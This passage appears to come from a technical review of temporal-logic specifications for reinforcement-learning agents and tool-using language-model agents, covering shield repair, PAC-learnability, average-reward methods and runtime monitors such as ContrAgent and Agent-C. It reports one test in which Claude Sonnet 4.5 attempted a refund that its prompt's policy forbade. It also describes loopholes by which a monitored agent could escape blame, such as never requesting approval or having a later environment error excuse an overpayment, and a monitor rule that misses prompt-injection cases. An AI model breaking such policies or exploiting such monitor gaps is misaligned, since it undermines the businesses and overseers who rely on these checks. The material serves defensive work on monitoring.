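*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall et al., 2025) builds shields from such specifications. One of its examples is a pump that keeps a mine from flooding but could ignite methane. The environment sets the variables `highwater` and `methane`, and the agent sets `pump`.

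| | Formula or meaning |
|---|---|
| Guarantee 1 | G(highwater → X pump) |
| Guarantee 2 | G(methane → X ¬pump) |
| Assumption 1 | After two consecutive steps of pumping, the water is no longer high |
| Assumption 2 | G(¬highwater ∨ ¬methane) |

The shield permits every action that follows the step rules and keeps the agent in the winning region, so the agent can also pump when the water is low, for instance while electricity is cheap.

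Suppose we replaced guarantee 1 in the mine example with a liveness requirement that high water must eventually clear, and assumed that methane always disappears for long enough to pump. The agent could then start pumping later from any state, so every state would be in the winning region, and the shield would let the agent leave the pump off forever. Georgescu and colleagues state that their shield keeps liveness achievable but does not enforce it. Like a STAR, it rules out unsafe moves, which would let the environment prevent the goal for good, but it has no live groups to make the agent pursue the goal.

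The shield also depends on the assumptions being true. If methane appears while the water is high, guarantee 1 requires the pump to be on at the next step and guarantee 2 requires it to be off. No action satisfies both, so the shield can't permit any action. The GR(1) formula still holds, but only because its left side is false.

### Repairing a specification during a run

Georgescu and colleagues add a program that checks the assumptions at every step. When one fails, the agent pauses and a repair procedure starts:

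1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow the trace that has just occurred.
2. A synthesis program checks whether some strategy can still keep all the guarantees. If so, it computes a new shield.
3. If not, it produces a counter-strategy, which shows how the environment could force a violation.
4. The learning program uses the counter-strategy to weaken the guarantees. The last two steps repeat until the guarantees are achievable, and the synthesis program then computes the new shield.

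In the mine, the procedure drops assumption 2 and changes guarantee 1 to G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump). If the specification also requires that high water eventually clears, it needs a new assumption, because methane could now persist forever and keep the pump off. Georgescu and colleagues assume GF(¬methane ∧ X ¬methane), which gives the agent recurring gaps long enough for two steps of pumping. Because this assumption is a liveness property, the checker can never observe a violation and can only warn an operator that no such gap has occurred for a long time.

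The repair was tested by training agents in a simulated mine where assumption 2 held and evaluating them in one where it could fail. The reward is negative because it consists of pumping costs and penalties for high water. The learning agents in this table are deep Q-networks, and their results are averaged over 10 training runs.

| Controller | Reward in the test | Runs that kept both repaired guarantees |
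|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | −821 | 0% |
| Fixed controller, repaired specification | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learning agent without a shield | −672 | 0% |
| Learning agent, original shield, which lets any action through when the guarantees conflict | −747 | 0% |
| Learning agent, shield with automatic repair | −765 | 100% |

Two other algorithms, which learn to respect constraints through training alone, kept the guarantees in every training run but in only about 1% of the tests. The repaired shield reduced the learning agent's reward only slightly, and the agent did much better than the fixed controller, which had the same compliance. Both repaired guarantees are safety properties. In this mine they also ensure that the water is cleared, because two steps without methane force two steps of pumping, but the compliance score did not measure that.

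The second test used the submarine game *Seaquest*. The original specification assumed that a dive uses one unit of oxygen per step. In the evaluation, this rate doubled once the supply fell to 48 of 64 units. The original shield failed in every run. With automatic repair, the agent never ran out of oxygen and earned an average reward of 59, compared with 76 for an agent whose designers had repaired the shield in advance. With five training runs each, this difference is within the margin of error. Agents trained with the two constraint-learning algorithms also never ran out of oxygen, but earned only 20 and 22.

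### What a repair can give up

The *Seaquest* specification also required the submarine to keep rescuing divers at four depths. In the published log of one repair, the procedure deleted this guarantee for the two deepest levels. The deletion is justified if the faster rate is permanent, because a full tank then lasts 32 steps, while a dive to the third level and back takes 34 in the model. But the reported success rate covers only the oxygen rule, because the shield cannot enforce the rescues, so a submarine that never rescued anyone could also score 100%.

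Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired guarantees are achievable and that any trace satisfying the old guarantees satisfies the new ones, though the reverse need not hold. The procedure tries small changes first, but it can in principle end with a guarantee that is always true. The logic also does not determine which guarantee to weaken. Dropping the methane rule would also have resolved the conflict in the mine, and Georgescu and colleagues weakened the pumping rule instead only because they judged an explosion to be the greater danger.

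A repair can also come too late. In the *Seaquest* model, a submarine at depth 72 with 20 units of oxygen left is safe at the slow rate, since it needs 18 steps and 18 units to surface. If the rate doubled at that point, it would need 36 units, and the procedure could only make the specification achievable again by weakening the oxygen rule itself. A submarine that starts with a full tank could always get back if the rate doubled when its oxygen reached 48, because it could be no deeper than 68 and would need 34 units to surface.

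Keeping the guarantees intact can also have a drawback. Suppose the shop's mail service crashes without notice while no refund is outstanding. The procedure drops the assumption that the service always gives notice, then checks whether the agent can still satisfy A to D. The agent can do so only by never paying another refund, since any refund might now miss the deadline in D. The procedure leaves D unchanged and computes a shield that blocks every refund. To prevent this, the shop would need a guarantee that customers with an approved refund eventually get their money, and the repair would then have to weaken either that guarantee or D.

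## Learning a policy from a temporal specification

A shield's designer has to know which outcomes each action can have. When these are unknown, an agent can use reinforcement learning to find out how its environment behaves by acting in it. The specification can then be the goal of learning, with the agent looking for a policy whose traces are most likely to satisfy it.

### Running the automaton alongside the MDP

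A policy that sees only the current state of the MDP may lack information it needs. Under A, a refund is right after an approval and wrong before one, but the shop's state might not record whether an approval has come. The automaton for A does record this. Researchers therefore run the automaton alongside the MDP, as in the safety games earlier but now with probabilities. The states of this product are pairs (s, q) of an MDP state and an automaton state, and its transition probabilities are

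P×((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = P(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s)), and 0 otherwise.

Here L(s) is the set of propositions true in s, and δ is the automaton's transition rule. The shop's propositions describe actions, so its states would have to include the latest action. A policy that depends only on the current pair can still respond to the past, because q serves as its memory. The agent doesn't need to know P, since it can observe each new state and update q itself.

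Some specifications, such as FG confirm, have no deterministic Büchi automaton. A nondeterministic one must guess when the endless run of confirmations begins, and in the product this guess becomes an extra choice for the agent. The product gives the right probabilities only if the agent can always guess well without knowing future random events. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) calls such automata "good for MDPs" and cites an earlier proof that every omega-regular property has one.

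The remaining step is to turn acceptance into rewards. This is easy for a requirement like E, which an approval can permanently satisfy. The designer gives a reward of 1 when the automaton first enters its accepting state and 0 at all other times. The expected total reward then equals the probability of satisfying E.

C is harder because the automaton has to keep returning to its accepting state forever. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for every transition into an accepting state. A policy that satisfies C with probability 0.5 then has an infinite expected total reward, and so does one that satisfies it with probability 0.9. To compare the two policies, the designer needs another way of adding up rewards.

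### How discounting can favour the worse policy

Most reinforcement learning algorithms discount rewards by multiplying a reward at step k by γᵏ, for some γ between 0 and 1. This keeps the total finite but makes it depend on when rewards arrive as well as whether they do.

Suppose the shop's agent only has to obtain an approval, F approve, and can ask for it in two ways. An automatic system answers at once, approving with probability 0.9 and otherwise refusing for good. A supervisor always approves, but only after a delay. Asking the supervisor is the better policy under F approve, because it succeeds with probability 1. The discounted values are as follows:

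| γ | Automatic system | Supervisor, after 20 actions | Supervisor, after 200 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.818 | 0.134 |
| 0.999 | 0.899 | 0.980 | 0.819 |
| 0.9999 | 0.900 | 0.998 | 0.980 |

With γ = 0.99, the agent learns to use the automatic system and fails in a tenth of its sessions. Raising γ to 0.999 corrects this if the supervisor causes a delay of 20 actions, but not if the delay is 200 actions. For any γ below 1, a long enough delay makes the agent choose the worse policy.

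*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a result by Alur and colleagues that no translation from "reach the target" to discounted rewards preserves optimal, or even near-optimal, policies in every MDP.

For any single MDP, some methods have a setting that yields an optimal policy. But Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, point out that this setting depends on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes a 2019 algorithm that picks γ based on assumptions about the unknown MDP. Choosing a γ extremely close to 1 as a precaution makes learning slow and often unstable.

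### Which specifications an agent can learn in every environment

A method other than discounting might avoid its failures. Yang and colleagues asked what any method could guarantee, using a standard called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The user picks a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must return a policy whose probability of satisfying the specification is within ε of the best possible. It must do this in every MDP, with a number of samples polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions.

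Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some number H, the first H steps of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies it. For example, "the first action is an authentication" is finitary, with H = 1.

Two imaginary shops show why F approve is not learnable. In both, the agent can ask for approval at a left desk or a right desk. Each request gets an answer with a small probability p, and if there is no answer, the agent may try again at either desk. In shop 1, every answer at the left desk is an approval and every answer at the right desk is a permanent refusal. In shop 2, the desks are swapped. The best policy always asks at the left desk in shop 1 and at the right desk in shop 2, and gets an approval with probability 1.

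1. Whatever policy the agent follows, some desk eventually answers, with probability 1. An answer that is an approval in one shop is a refusal in the other, so the policy's success probabilities in the two shops add up to 1.
2. For any ε below 0.5, a policy can therefore be within ε of the best in at most one of the shops.
3. Until a desk answers, the two shops produce the same observations with the same probabilities. A learner that has seen no answer will therefore, in at least one of the shops, return a good policy at most half the time.
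4. The chance of N requests without an answer is (1 − p)ᴺ, so in that shop the learner fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. Keeping this at or below δ requires N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, the learner needs at least 161 requests if p is 0.01, about 16,000 if p is 0.0001, and 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The shops have three states and two actions in every case. A bound that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions would therefore be the same for every p, but the number of requests needed exceeds any fixed bound when p is small enough. The argument also covers a learner that can try any action in any state without first having to reach that state.

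The proof for other formulas adapts the two-shop example, using a trace whose outcome could still change after any number of steps. For example, B caps every refund at 42 dollars. Idling forever satisfies B, but a 50-dollar refund after any number of idle steps would permanently violate it. Yang and colleagues show that every non-finitary formula has such a trace, either a satisfying one that could still fail at any point or a violating one that could still succeed. They then build a pair of MDPs in which the agent waits for an unknown time before one of two rare transitions decides the outcome.

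They also ran existing algorithms on the F approve problem, in its abstract form, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as p fell. A second test, in which a robot had to reach a goal on a grid, gave similar results. The algorithms eventually learned good policies, but a user who doesn't know p cannot tell when to stop.

### Why "never" is as hard as "eventually"

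The safety property "the agent never receives a refusal" fails in the same two shops, because avoiding refusals there means asking at the desk that approves. *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) gives an even simpler example, in which the agent must stay in its starting state forever. One action always keeps it there, and the other leaves with probability p.

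Suppose the shop's agent can pay refunds through either of two payment functions, and one of them has a one-in-a-million chance on each call of paying out more than 42 dollars, whatever amount the agent enters. A learner that tests this function 100,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the fault, but an agent that uses it forever will violate B with probability 1. A monitor can recognise an oversized refund when it occurs, whereas the learner has to predict whether one will ever occur.

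Among LTL properties, therefore, only safety properties are PAC learnable, and not all of them are. Every finitary property is a safety property, because a violation is final by step H at the latest. This makes PAC learning impossible for every liveness property that LTL can express, except the trivial one that every trace satisfies. It is also impossible for the shop's three safety requirements, A, B and D, which are not finitary. D sets a deadline for each confirmation, but no limit on when the next refund might come.

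The result is also stronger than one that Alur and colleagues published at about the same time. They proved that at least one safety specification is not PAC-learnable, while Yang and colleagues identified exactly which LTL formulas are PAC-learnable.

### Fixing the horizon

There are several ways around the theorem, each of which gives up part of the standard. One is to use only finitary specifications. If the shop closes every session after 50 actions and checks each session separately, all five of its requirements become finitary, with H = 50.

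For such specifications, Yang and colleagues combine the automaton with a known algorithm for tasks of fixed length. The number of samples needed grows polynomially with H and the size of the product, but the product can be very large because the automaton's size may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Plain LTL is also clumsy for expressing time limits. For example, "a holds for 100 steps" needs a conjunction of 100 terms, so some researchers have designed languages that express time limits directly.

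The guarantee covers only a horizon of 50 actions. Even within that horizon, if the best policy never breaks a rule and the learned policy is within ε = 0.01 of the best, the learned policy may still break the rule in up to one session in 100. In 1,000 sessions that could mean 10 violations, and the guarantee does not rule out that all of them are large refunds.

### Knowing something about the environment

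Another solution is to assume some knowledge of the MDP. If the agent in the two shops knew which transitions were possible, it could pick the right desk without sampling. Knowing a lower bound on the smallest positive transition probability would also be enough, because that limits how long a rare event can go unobserved.

Perez and colleagues use a different quantity, the ε-recurrence time T. Under a fixed policy, an agent in a finite MDP eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. T is the smallest number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the agent has visited every state in such a set at least twice. By then, the agent's past behavior usually shows what it will keep doing forever. T for the whole MDP is the largest such time over all policies that choose one fixed action in each state.

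Their algorithm, ω-PAC, takes T as an input and works on the product of MDP and automaton:

1. It treats each state–action pair as unknown until it has sampled that pair k times. In its model of the MDP, an unknown pair leads to an imaginary state where the specification is certain to hold.
2. It computes the best policy in this model. The optimism about unknown pairs makes the policy seek them out.
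3. It follows the policy for T steps from the start, updates its counts and returns to step 2.
4. It stops when it knows every pair that the policy could reach within T steps.

If N is the number of states and K the number of actions, the algorithm needs

k = ln(2NK/δ) · N²T² / (2ε²), rounded up.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the method then returns a policy within 6ε of the best. The total number of samples is polynomial in T and the usual quantities. This is consistent with the theorem because the bound depends on T, which grows as p shrinks in the example of the two shops.

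In one test, an agent on a grid had to keep returning to two cells while avoiding a trap. The product had 12 states and 4 actions, with T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. For these values, the formula requires about 71 million samples (k) of each state–action pair to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the best probability. The algorithm took about 40 minutes, and every policy that Perez and colleagues observed was optimal. In a second test, on a chain of 8 states, much smaller values of k usually sufficed. These results suggest that the bounds are far from tight, at least on small problems.

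The harder question is how anyone would know T. Perez and colleagues give an upper bound based on the smallest transition probability p_min:

T ≤ 2N · log(ε/2) / log(1 − p_min^N).

On the grid, a move fails with probability 0.2. If that is the smallest transition probability, the bound is about 22 billion steps, although T is actually 19. A user who knows only p_min therefore has a guarantee only in principle, because it requires more samples than anyone could collect.

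An algorithm can also do without such knowledge by reporting how good its policy is. Yang and colleagues mention one that runs for a fixed time and then returns a policy and a value of ε. If the environment contains a hidden, rare event, ε can be 1, which gives no guarantee about the policy.

### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

A learner can also guess the missing quantity and keep improving its guess. At stage k, the algorithm of Palasamudram and colleagues assumes that the smallest transition probability is at least 1/2ᵏ and sets both ε and δ to 1/2ᵏ. It collects enough samples for a PAC guarantee with these values, then returns the best policy it can find. The algorithm handles reachability, where the agent must get to some target state. Reachability is also the core of the general problem, because an optimal policy for any LTL formula first has to reach the part of the product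 where it can satisfy the formula with probability 1.

The proof has three steps. Once 1/2ᵏ is below the true smallest probability, the PAC guarantee holds at every later stage. Once 1/2ᵏ is also smaller than the gap between the best policies and the next best, any policy within 1/2ᵏ of the best must be optimal. The failure probabilities 1/2ᵏ have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail, and from some stage on the algorithm returns only optimal policies.

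In a shop where the rarest transition has probability 0.0001, the guarantee starts to apply at stage 14, because 2¹⁴ (16,384) is the first power of two above 1/0.0001, or 10,000. But the agent doesn't know this probability. At stage 10 it might hold an optimal policy, or one that looks optimal because the rare transition hasn't happened yet, and its data may not show which. This is consistent with the theorem, which allows eventual success but rules out a stopping rule that works everywhere.

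Other results in the limit give weaker guarantees. Le and colleagues (2024) translate LTL objectives into average rewards and solve a sequence of discounted problems with γ approaching 1. Palasamudram and colleagues object that this shows the learned policies approach the best value, but doesn't show when optimal policies appear. They also note that a 2025 method with "regret-free" guarantees may produce suboptimal policies infinitely often.

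### Average reward and absolute liveness

The methods described so far let the agent restart from the initial state at any time. A shop agent that serves one customer after another, or a plant controller, may have only one uninterrupted run. Kazemi and colleagues designed a method for this case. It maximises the average reward per step over an infinite run, so a reward counts the same however late it comes.

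With a reward of 1 for each accepting transition, maximising the average reward alone can favour a policy that is less likely to satisfy the specification. Suppose one policy has a 60% chance of entering a loop in which every transition is accepting, and otherwise gets stuck where no transition is accepting. Its expected average reward is 0.6. Another policy always enters a loop in which every second transition is accepting, so it satisfies the specification with probability 1, but its average reward is only 0.5.

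Kazemi and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring the MDP to be communicating, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other under some policy. An agent that enters the bad part can then leave it. This condition also excludes the two shops with a permanent refusal and any other environment where a mistake is irreversible.

The method also requires the specification to be an absolute liveness property. This means that some trace satisfies it, and that any satisfying trace still does after a finite sequence of steps is added at the front. In LTL, φ is an absolute liveness property if it is satisfiable and equivalent to F φ. F approve, GF confirm and FG confirm all qualify. Every absolute liveness property is a liveness property, but not every liveness property is absolute. C is not, because endless idling satisfies it but a refund followed by endless idling does not. If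 the shop's state records whether a refund awaits confirmation, the designer can write C as GF ¬owing, which is an absolute liveness property.

Kazemi and colleagues suggest that F φ can replace any φ, since F φ has the required form if some trace satisfies φ. For safety requirements, this replacement changes the meaning badly. F B holds if every refund from some point on is at most 42 dollars, so it allows any finite number of oversized refunds before then.

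In a communicating MDP, the highest probability of satisfying an absolute liveness property is either 0 or 1. If the agent can satisfy the property from some state, it can first travel to that state, and the steps on the way cannot violate the property.

### Resetting the automaton instead of the environment

Even if the MDP is communicating, its product with the automaton may not be. For example, an automaton for "from some point on a always holds, or from some point on a never holds" may have to commit to one of the two options, after which no action leads back to the other.

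The method therefore gives the agent an extra action that returns the automaton to its start state and leaves the environment as it is. From any pair (s, q), the agent can now travel to the environment's initial state, reset the automaton and continue to any other pair in the product, so the product is communicating too. The rewards are 1 for an accepting transition, a negative number c for a reset and 0 for anything else.

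A reset is harmless if the agent uses it finitely often, because the steps before the last reset are a finite sequence at the front of the trace. With endless resets, however, the agent could collect rewards without satisfying the specification. Suppose a policy resets every tenth step and makes an accepting transition on the other nine. With c = −1, its average reward is 0.8, more than that of a policy that satisfies the specification with an accepting transition every second step. With c = −10, its average is −0.1. In general, the penalty must exceed 1/f, where f is a lower bound on the reset frequency of any policy that resets forever. The designer doesn't know f, so choosing c raises the same difficulty as choosing γ did.

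Kazemi and colleagues prove that, for a suitable c, a standard algorithm called differential Q-learning finds a policy that satisfies the specification with the highest possible probability. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of the average reward and rates each action by how much better or worse than average it turns out. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and it gives no bound on the number of samples needed.

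### Tests without restarts

Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with two earlier discounting-based methods on ten benchmarks with 4 to 2,592 states. In the first test, no method could restart the environment. They drew 200 random combinations of settings for each method and benchmark, and trained with each combination for 10 million steps. On many benchmarks, none of the combinations worked for the earlier methods. On every benchmark, some combinations for the new method produced a policy that satisfied the specification with probability 1, though others failed.

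In the second test, the earlier methods could restart, and the researchers tuned all settings by hand. All three methods found optimal policies. The new method, still without restarts, was the fastest on three benchmarks, tied on one and slower than the faster of the two earlier methods on six. Its advantage is therefore learning without restarts rather than speed. A reset penalty of −1 worked on most benchmarks, but one needed −150.

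Kazemi and colleagues also extended the method to agents that have a separate reward to maximize. On most steps the agent collects this reward, but with probability β per step it enters a phase in which every step adds a penalty until it makes an accepting transition. With a small enough β and large enough penalties, the learned policy satisfies the specification whenever that is possible, and its average reward is within any chosen margin of the best. In seven further tests, the agents satisfied their specifications with probability 1 and earned close to the highest possible reward.

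All of these tests used tables with a separate entry for each state and action. Larger problems would require neural networks, which Kazemi and colleagues leave to future work.

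## Writing temporal requirements for tool-using language-model agents

The methods described so far start from a formula and a list of propositions. A company that deploys a language-model agent usually has only a policy document written for human staff and a log of tool calls. Someone has to work out which propositions can be checked from the log, then translate each sentence of the policy into a formula over those propositions.

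### What the tool-call interface reveals

ContrAgent, the system that Xiao and colleagues built, stores the events so far, a set of named facts such as the caller's identity, and a set of counters. Every atomic proposition is a fixed test on this record and the current step, and no language model takes part in the test. The record supports these kinds of test, among others:

| What the monitor observes | Example for the shop |
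|---|---|
| Tool name | The step is a refund |
| Arguments | The amount is at most 42 dollars |
| Result | The approval request came back granted |
| Permissions | The caller may issue refunds |
| Counters | The agent has paid at most two refunds so far |
| Stored facts | The customer number in the call equals the one stored at authentication |
| Origin of a value | The account number came from an email, not from the customer |

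The last test needs a rule for deciding where a value came from. In an experiment on malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs, ContrAgent treated a value as untrusted if it appeared in a tool's output but not in the user's message. This rule still works if the agent adds text around a copied address, but fails if the agent rewrites the value, for example by spelling out an account number in words.

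ContrAgent can search messages for a text pattern, so it can check whether a reply contains the word "refund" but not whether the reply is misleading. It also can't access facts in the shop's database unless a tool call returns them. For τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations with written policies, Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules that a monitor can check from tool names, arguments and call order. They left out the rules that need facts from the database.

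A customer's consent is hard to observe because it comes in free text. Kamath and colleagues therefore gave their agents an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, whose only function is to record the customer's approval in the trace. But the agent makes this call itself, so the trace shows only that the agent reported an approval.

### From a refund policy to formulas

Suppose the shop's policy has four clauses:

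1. The agent pays a refund only after approval.
2. The agent confirms every refund to the customer.
3. The refunds in one session add up to at most 100 dollars.
4. The agent refunds an order only if the authenticated customer owns it.

Clause 1 is a precedence requirement, which allows one event only after another. It is requirement A, ¬refund W approve.

Clause 2 is a response requirement, in which one event must lead to another. It is requirement C, G(refund → F confirm). The clause gives no deadline, so whoever translates it should ask whether the shop wants D instead.

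Clause 3 needs a counter for the total refunded, and its formula is G(total ≤ 100). In the earlier six-step session, the agent refunded 30 and 40 dollars, so another refund of 40 dollars would bring the total to 110 and violate the clause. To prevent this, the monitor has to add the proposed amount before the call runs and subtract it if the monitor blocks the call. The clause doesn't specify what happens when the payment system rejects a refund. If the monitor still counts the amount, a few failed attempts could use up the limit without the customer receiving any money.

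ContrAgent's published counters include the number of calls and tokens, but not the sum of refund amounts, so the shop would have to add a counter for that.

### Variables for customers and orders

Clause 4 compares values from different steps. In the following session, order 501 belongs to customer 17 and order 502 belongs to customer 23:

1. authenticate, which returns customer 17
2. approve a refund on order 501
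3. refund 30 dollars on order 501
4. refund 30 dollars on order 502

Steps 3 and 4 both become {refund, small}, so no formula over the shop's propositions can identify the refund on someone else's order.

The shop could make the comparison during grounding by storing the customer number at authentication and checking it against the number in each refund call. This works as long as each refund call includes the owner's number and the monitor only needs to store one customer number at a time.

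A more general solution is a first-order extension of temporal logic. Propositions then take arguments, and formulas can use the quantifiers ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("for some"). This also improves clause 1, which can now require an approval for the same order:

∀o (¬refund(o) W approve(o)).

The quantifier covers every possible order number, but the monitor only has to consider those in the trace, because an order without a refund cannot have violated the rule. For the session above, the formula expands to

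(¬refund(501) W approve(501)) ∧ (¬refund(502) W approve(502)).

Each half is an ordinary LTL formula with its own copy of the three-state automaton for A. The second half fails at step 4, but the original version of A holds in this session because the approval for order 501 comes before both refunds.

Agent-C, the system of Kamath and colleagues, handles such rules by numbering the steps. In a simplified form of their translation, clause 4 becomes

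∀t ∀o [refund(t, o) → ∃t′ ∃u (t′ < t ∧ auth(t′, u) ∧ owner(o) = u)].

If the agent refunds order o at step t, it must have authenticated the order's owner u at some earlier step t′. Agent-C replaces the variables with values from the trace. "For all t" becomes a conjunction with one part for each step so far, and "for some t′" becomes a disjunction over the steps before t. At step 3, only customer 17 has been authenticated, and that customer owns order 501. At step 4, the refunded order belongs to customer 23, who has not been authenticated, so the formula is false.

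Invariant Labs, a company that makes security tools for agents, instead writes rules that describe violations, such as sending a message with link previews enabled after reading an email. The analyser looks for values in the trace that meet all of a rule's conditions, and every match is a violation.

The trace doesn't show who owns an order, so Agent-C looks up the owner with a read-only function that the tool's developer supplies. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the database. They use the same kind of lookup to enforce a policy that refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. In one test, a user who had paid by credit card asked for a refund to a PayPal account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its prompt contained the policy. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

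Variables also make monitoring take more memory. A monitor for A stores one of three states, but a monitor for the first-order version needs a state for every order seen so far, so its memory use can grow with the trace. Agent-C's language has no operator for the next step, so it cannot directly express the three-action deadline in D, while ContrAgent has this operator but no quantifiers.

### Separating the agent's failures from the environment's

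An agent can violate a rule through no fault of its own. Suppose the approval service should return a maximum amount for each refund, but returns an error message instead. The agent then has no limit to follow. Xiao and colleagues separate such cases with assume–guarantee contracts, which engineers use to design systems from components. A contract pairs an assumption about the environment with a guarantee by the agent. As in a GR(1) specification, the agent must keep the guarantee only if the assumption holds.

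The propositions are divided in the same way. The agent controls its tool calls and their arguments, and the environment controls the tools' results, the user's messages, the permissions and the actions of any other agents. An assumption can use only the environment's propositions, while a guarantee can use both kinds. The shop's "approve" proposition has to be split in two, because the agent requests approval and someone else grants it.

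Each contract has one of three values:

| Value | While the session runs | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | The guarantee is permanently violated and the assumption is not | The assumption holds and the guarantee does not |
| Idle | The assumption is permanently violated | The assumption does not hold |
| Active | Neither of the above | Both hold |

For the shop, the assumption could be that the approval service never returns an invalid limit, and the guarantee could be that every refund is within the limit. If the service returns a limit of 50 dollars and the agent refunds 60, the contract fails. If the service returns an error message, the contract becomes idle. For a set of contracts, ContrAgent reports separately whether any assumption failed and whether the agent broke any guarantee.

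This definition can excuse a mistake the agent made before the environment failed. Suppose the agent pays a 60-dollar refund against a limit of 50, and two steps later the service returns an error message. The assumption is now permanently violated, so the value changes from fail to idle. A monitor that checks calls in advance would have blocked the refund, but anyone who scores the finished trace sees only a failure of the environment. The shop could keep the error from excusing the overpayment by moving the condition into the guarantee, so that the agent may pay only if it has a valid limit and the amount is within it.

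The assumption "an approval eventually comes" would create a different loophole. An agent could make it false by never asking for approval.

### Testing a set of rules for conflicts

Before using a set of contracts, Xiao and colleagues check each one separately. Some environment must be able to meet the assumption, and some agent must be able to fulfil the contract. They then test whether all the assumptions and guarantees can be true together on at least one trace.

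Suppose the shop has these three rules:

- Every session includes a confirmation: F confirm.
- The agent sends no confirmation until approval: ¬confirm W approve.
- During a trial period, no approvals occur: G ¬approve.

Any two of these rules can be satisfied together, but all three cannot. They form a minimal unsatisfiable core, an unsatisfiable set of rules that becomes satisfiable if any one is removed. ContrAgent lists all such cores, so the shop knows which rules to reconsider.

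A core counts as a conflict only if its assumptions can hold together. If the first rule applied only to registered customers and the third only to guests, they would never apply in the same session. The logic treats numeric conditions such as "at most 5 calls" and "more than 7 calls" as unrelated propositions, so ContrAgent adds the fact that these two exclude each other.

The test can miss conflicts that arise only after the agent has done something. The earlier conflict between C and the limit of one confirmation per session is an example. An agent that pays no refunds satisfies both rules, so the test finds no conflict. The shop could find it by adding the situation it cares about, such as a refund after a confirmation:

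F(confirm ∧ F refund).

No trace satisfies this formula together with both rules.

### A catalogue of general requirements

Some requirements apply to agents in any business. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) collects such requirements for systems of several agents. A host agent receives the user's request, divides it into sub-tasks and assigns them to other agents or tools. A separate model, the task lifecycle, describes the states of a single sub-task, from "created" to "completed", "canceled" or "error".

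The first version of the catalogue, from October 2025, had 17 properties for the host agent and 14 for the task lifecycle. The revised version has 16 and 14. Most of its formulas use the branching-time logic CTL, which extends the operators of LTL with A ("in every possible future") and E ("in at least one possible future"). The examples below use shortened names.

| Category | Host agent | Task lifecycle | Example | Formula |
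|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness | 6 | 6 | Every request eventually gets a response | AG(request → AF response) |
| Safety | 5 | 5 | The host agent uses an outside agent or tool only if it has passed validation | AG(invoke → validated) |
| Completeness | 1 | 0 | Every request leads to a plan or a clarification | AG(request → AF(plan ∨ clarify)) |
| Fairness | 2 | 0 | Every call to another agent eventually gets a reply | AG(call → AF reply) |
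| Reachability | 2 | 0 | It is always possible to reach a response | EF response |
| Transition constraints | 0 | 3 | A sub-task waiting for a retry moves to "dispatching" if the retry policy permits | AG((retry ∧ permitted) → AX dispatching) |

These categories group the requirements by purpose, and they overlap under Alpern and Schneider's definitions. The completeness and fairness examples have the same form as C, so they are liveness properties, and the transition constraints are safety properties. The fairness properties concern outside services that the host agent does not control, so they would be assumptions in a contract.

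EF response holds if at least one possible run produces a response, so reachability is not a property of single traces. The formula is also weaker than its description, because it only requires that a response be possible from the start. "Always possible" would be AG EF response.

Allegrini and colleagues leave checking actual code against these properties to future work, so their catalogue lists what to specify but does not show how often agents fail.

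### Translation by language models

Writing such formulas takes training that most policy authors lack, so both groups that built monitors also tried language models as translators. ContrAgent does this in three steps:

1. A language model turns a sentence into a formula with placeholders. "No refund before approval" might become ¬P₁ W P₂.
2. An ordinary program replaces each placeholder with a test from the fixed list, so the formula uses only tests that the monitor can run.
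3. The system translates the finished formula back into natural language, and a person reviews it.

Xiao and colleagues used rules that people had inspected in this way, and they leave the correctness of fully automatic translation to future work.

To test translated rules in practice, Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C rules from the retail policy of τ-bench, then ran an agent based on the small model Qwen3-8B under them. The agent followed the policy in 100% of tasks and completed 42.11% of them, the same results as under the handwritten rules. The generated rules did contain some unnecessary checks.

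This is encouraging, but it covers one policy and one agent, and it measures outcomes rather than the accuracy of each formula. The test also used only ordinary customer requests. These tend to reveal rules that are too strict, because such rules block legitimate work, but a rule that is too lenient can go unnoticed until a customer tries to exploit it.

### Formulas that mean something else

A formula can be well formed and still have the wrong meaning. One of the published examples by Xiao and colleagues is the rule that after reading untrusted content, the agent must reconfirm before it sends anything. Their formula is equivalent to

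¬send W reconfirm.

It doesn't mention reading at all. The sentence and the formula give different results for some sessions:

| Session | Under the sentence | Under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| read, send | forbidden | forbidden |
| read, reconfirm, send | allowed | allowed |
| send | allowed | forbidden |
| reconfirm, read, send | forbidden | allowed |

The last session is the dangerous one, because the confirmation came before the agent read the content that might have manipulated it. Xiao and colleagues tried the rule on a constructed violation and a compliant session, and it gave the expected result for both. Sessions like the first two in the table cannot reveal the mistake. A formula closer to the sentence is

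G(read → (¬send W reconfirm)).

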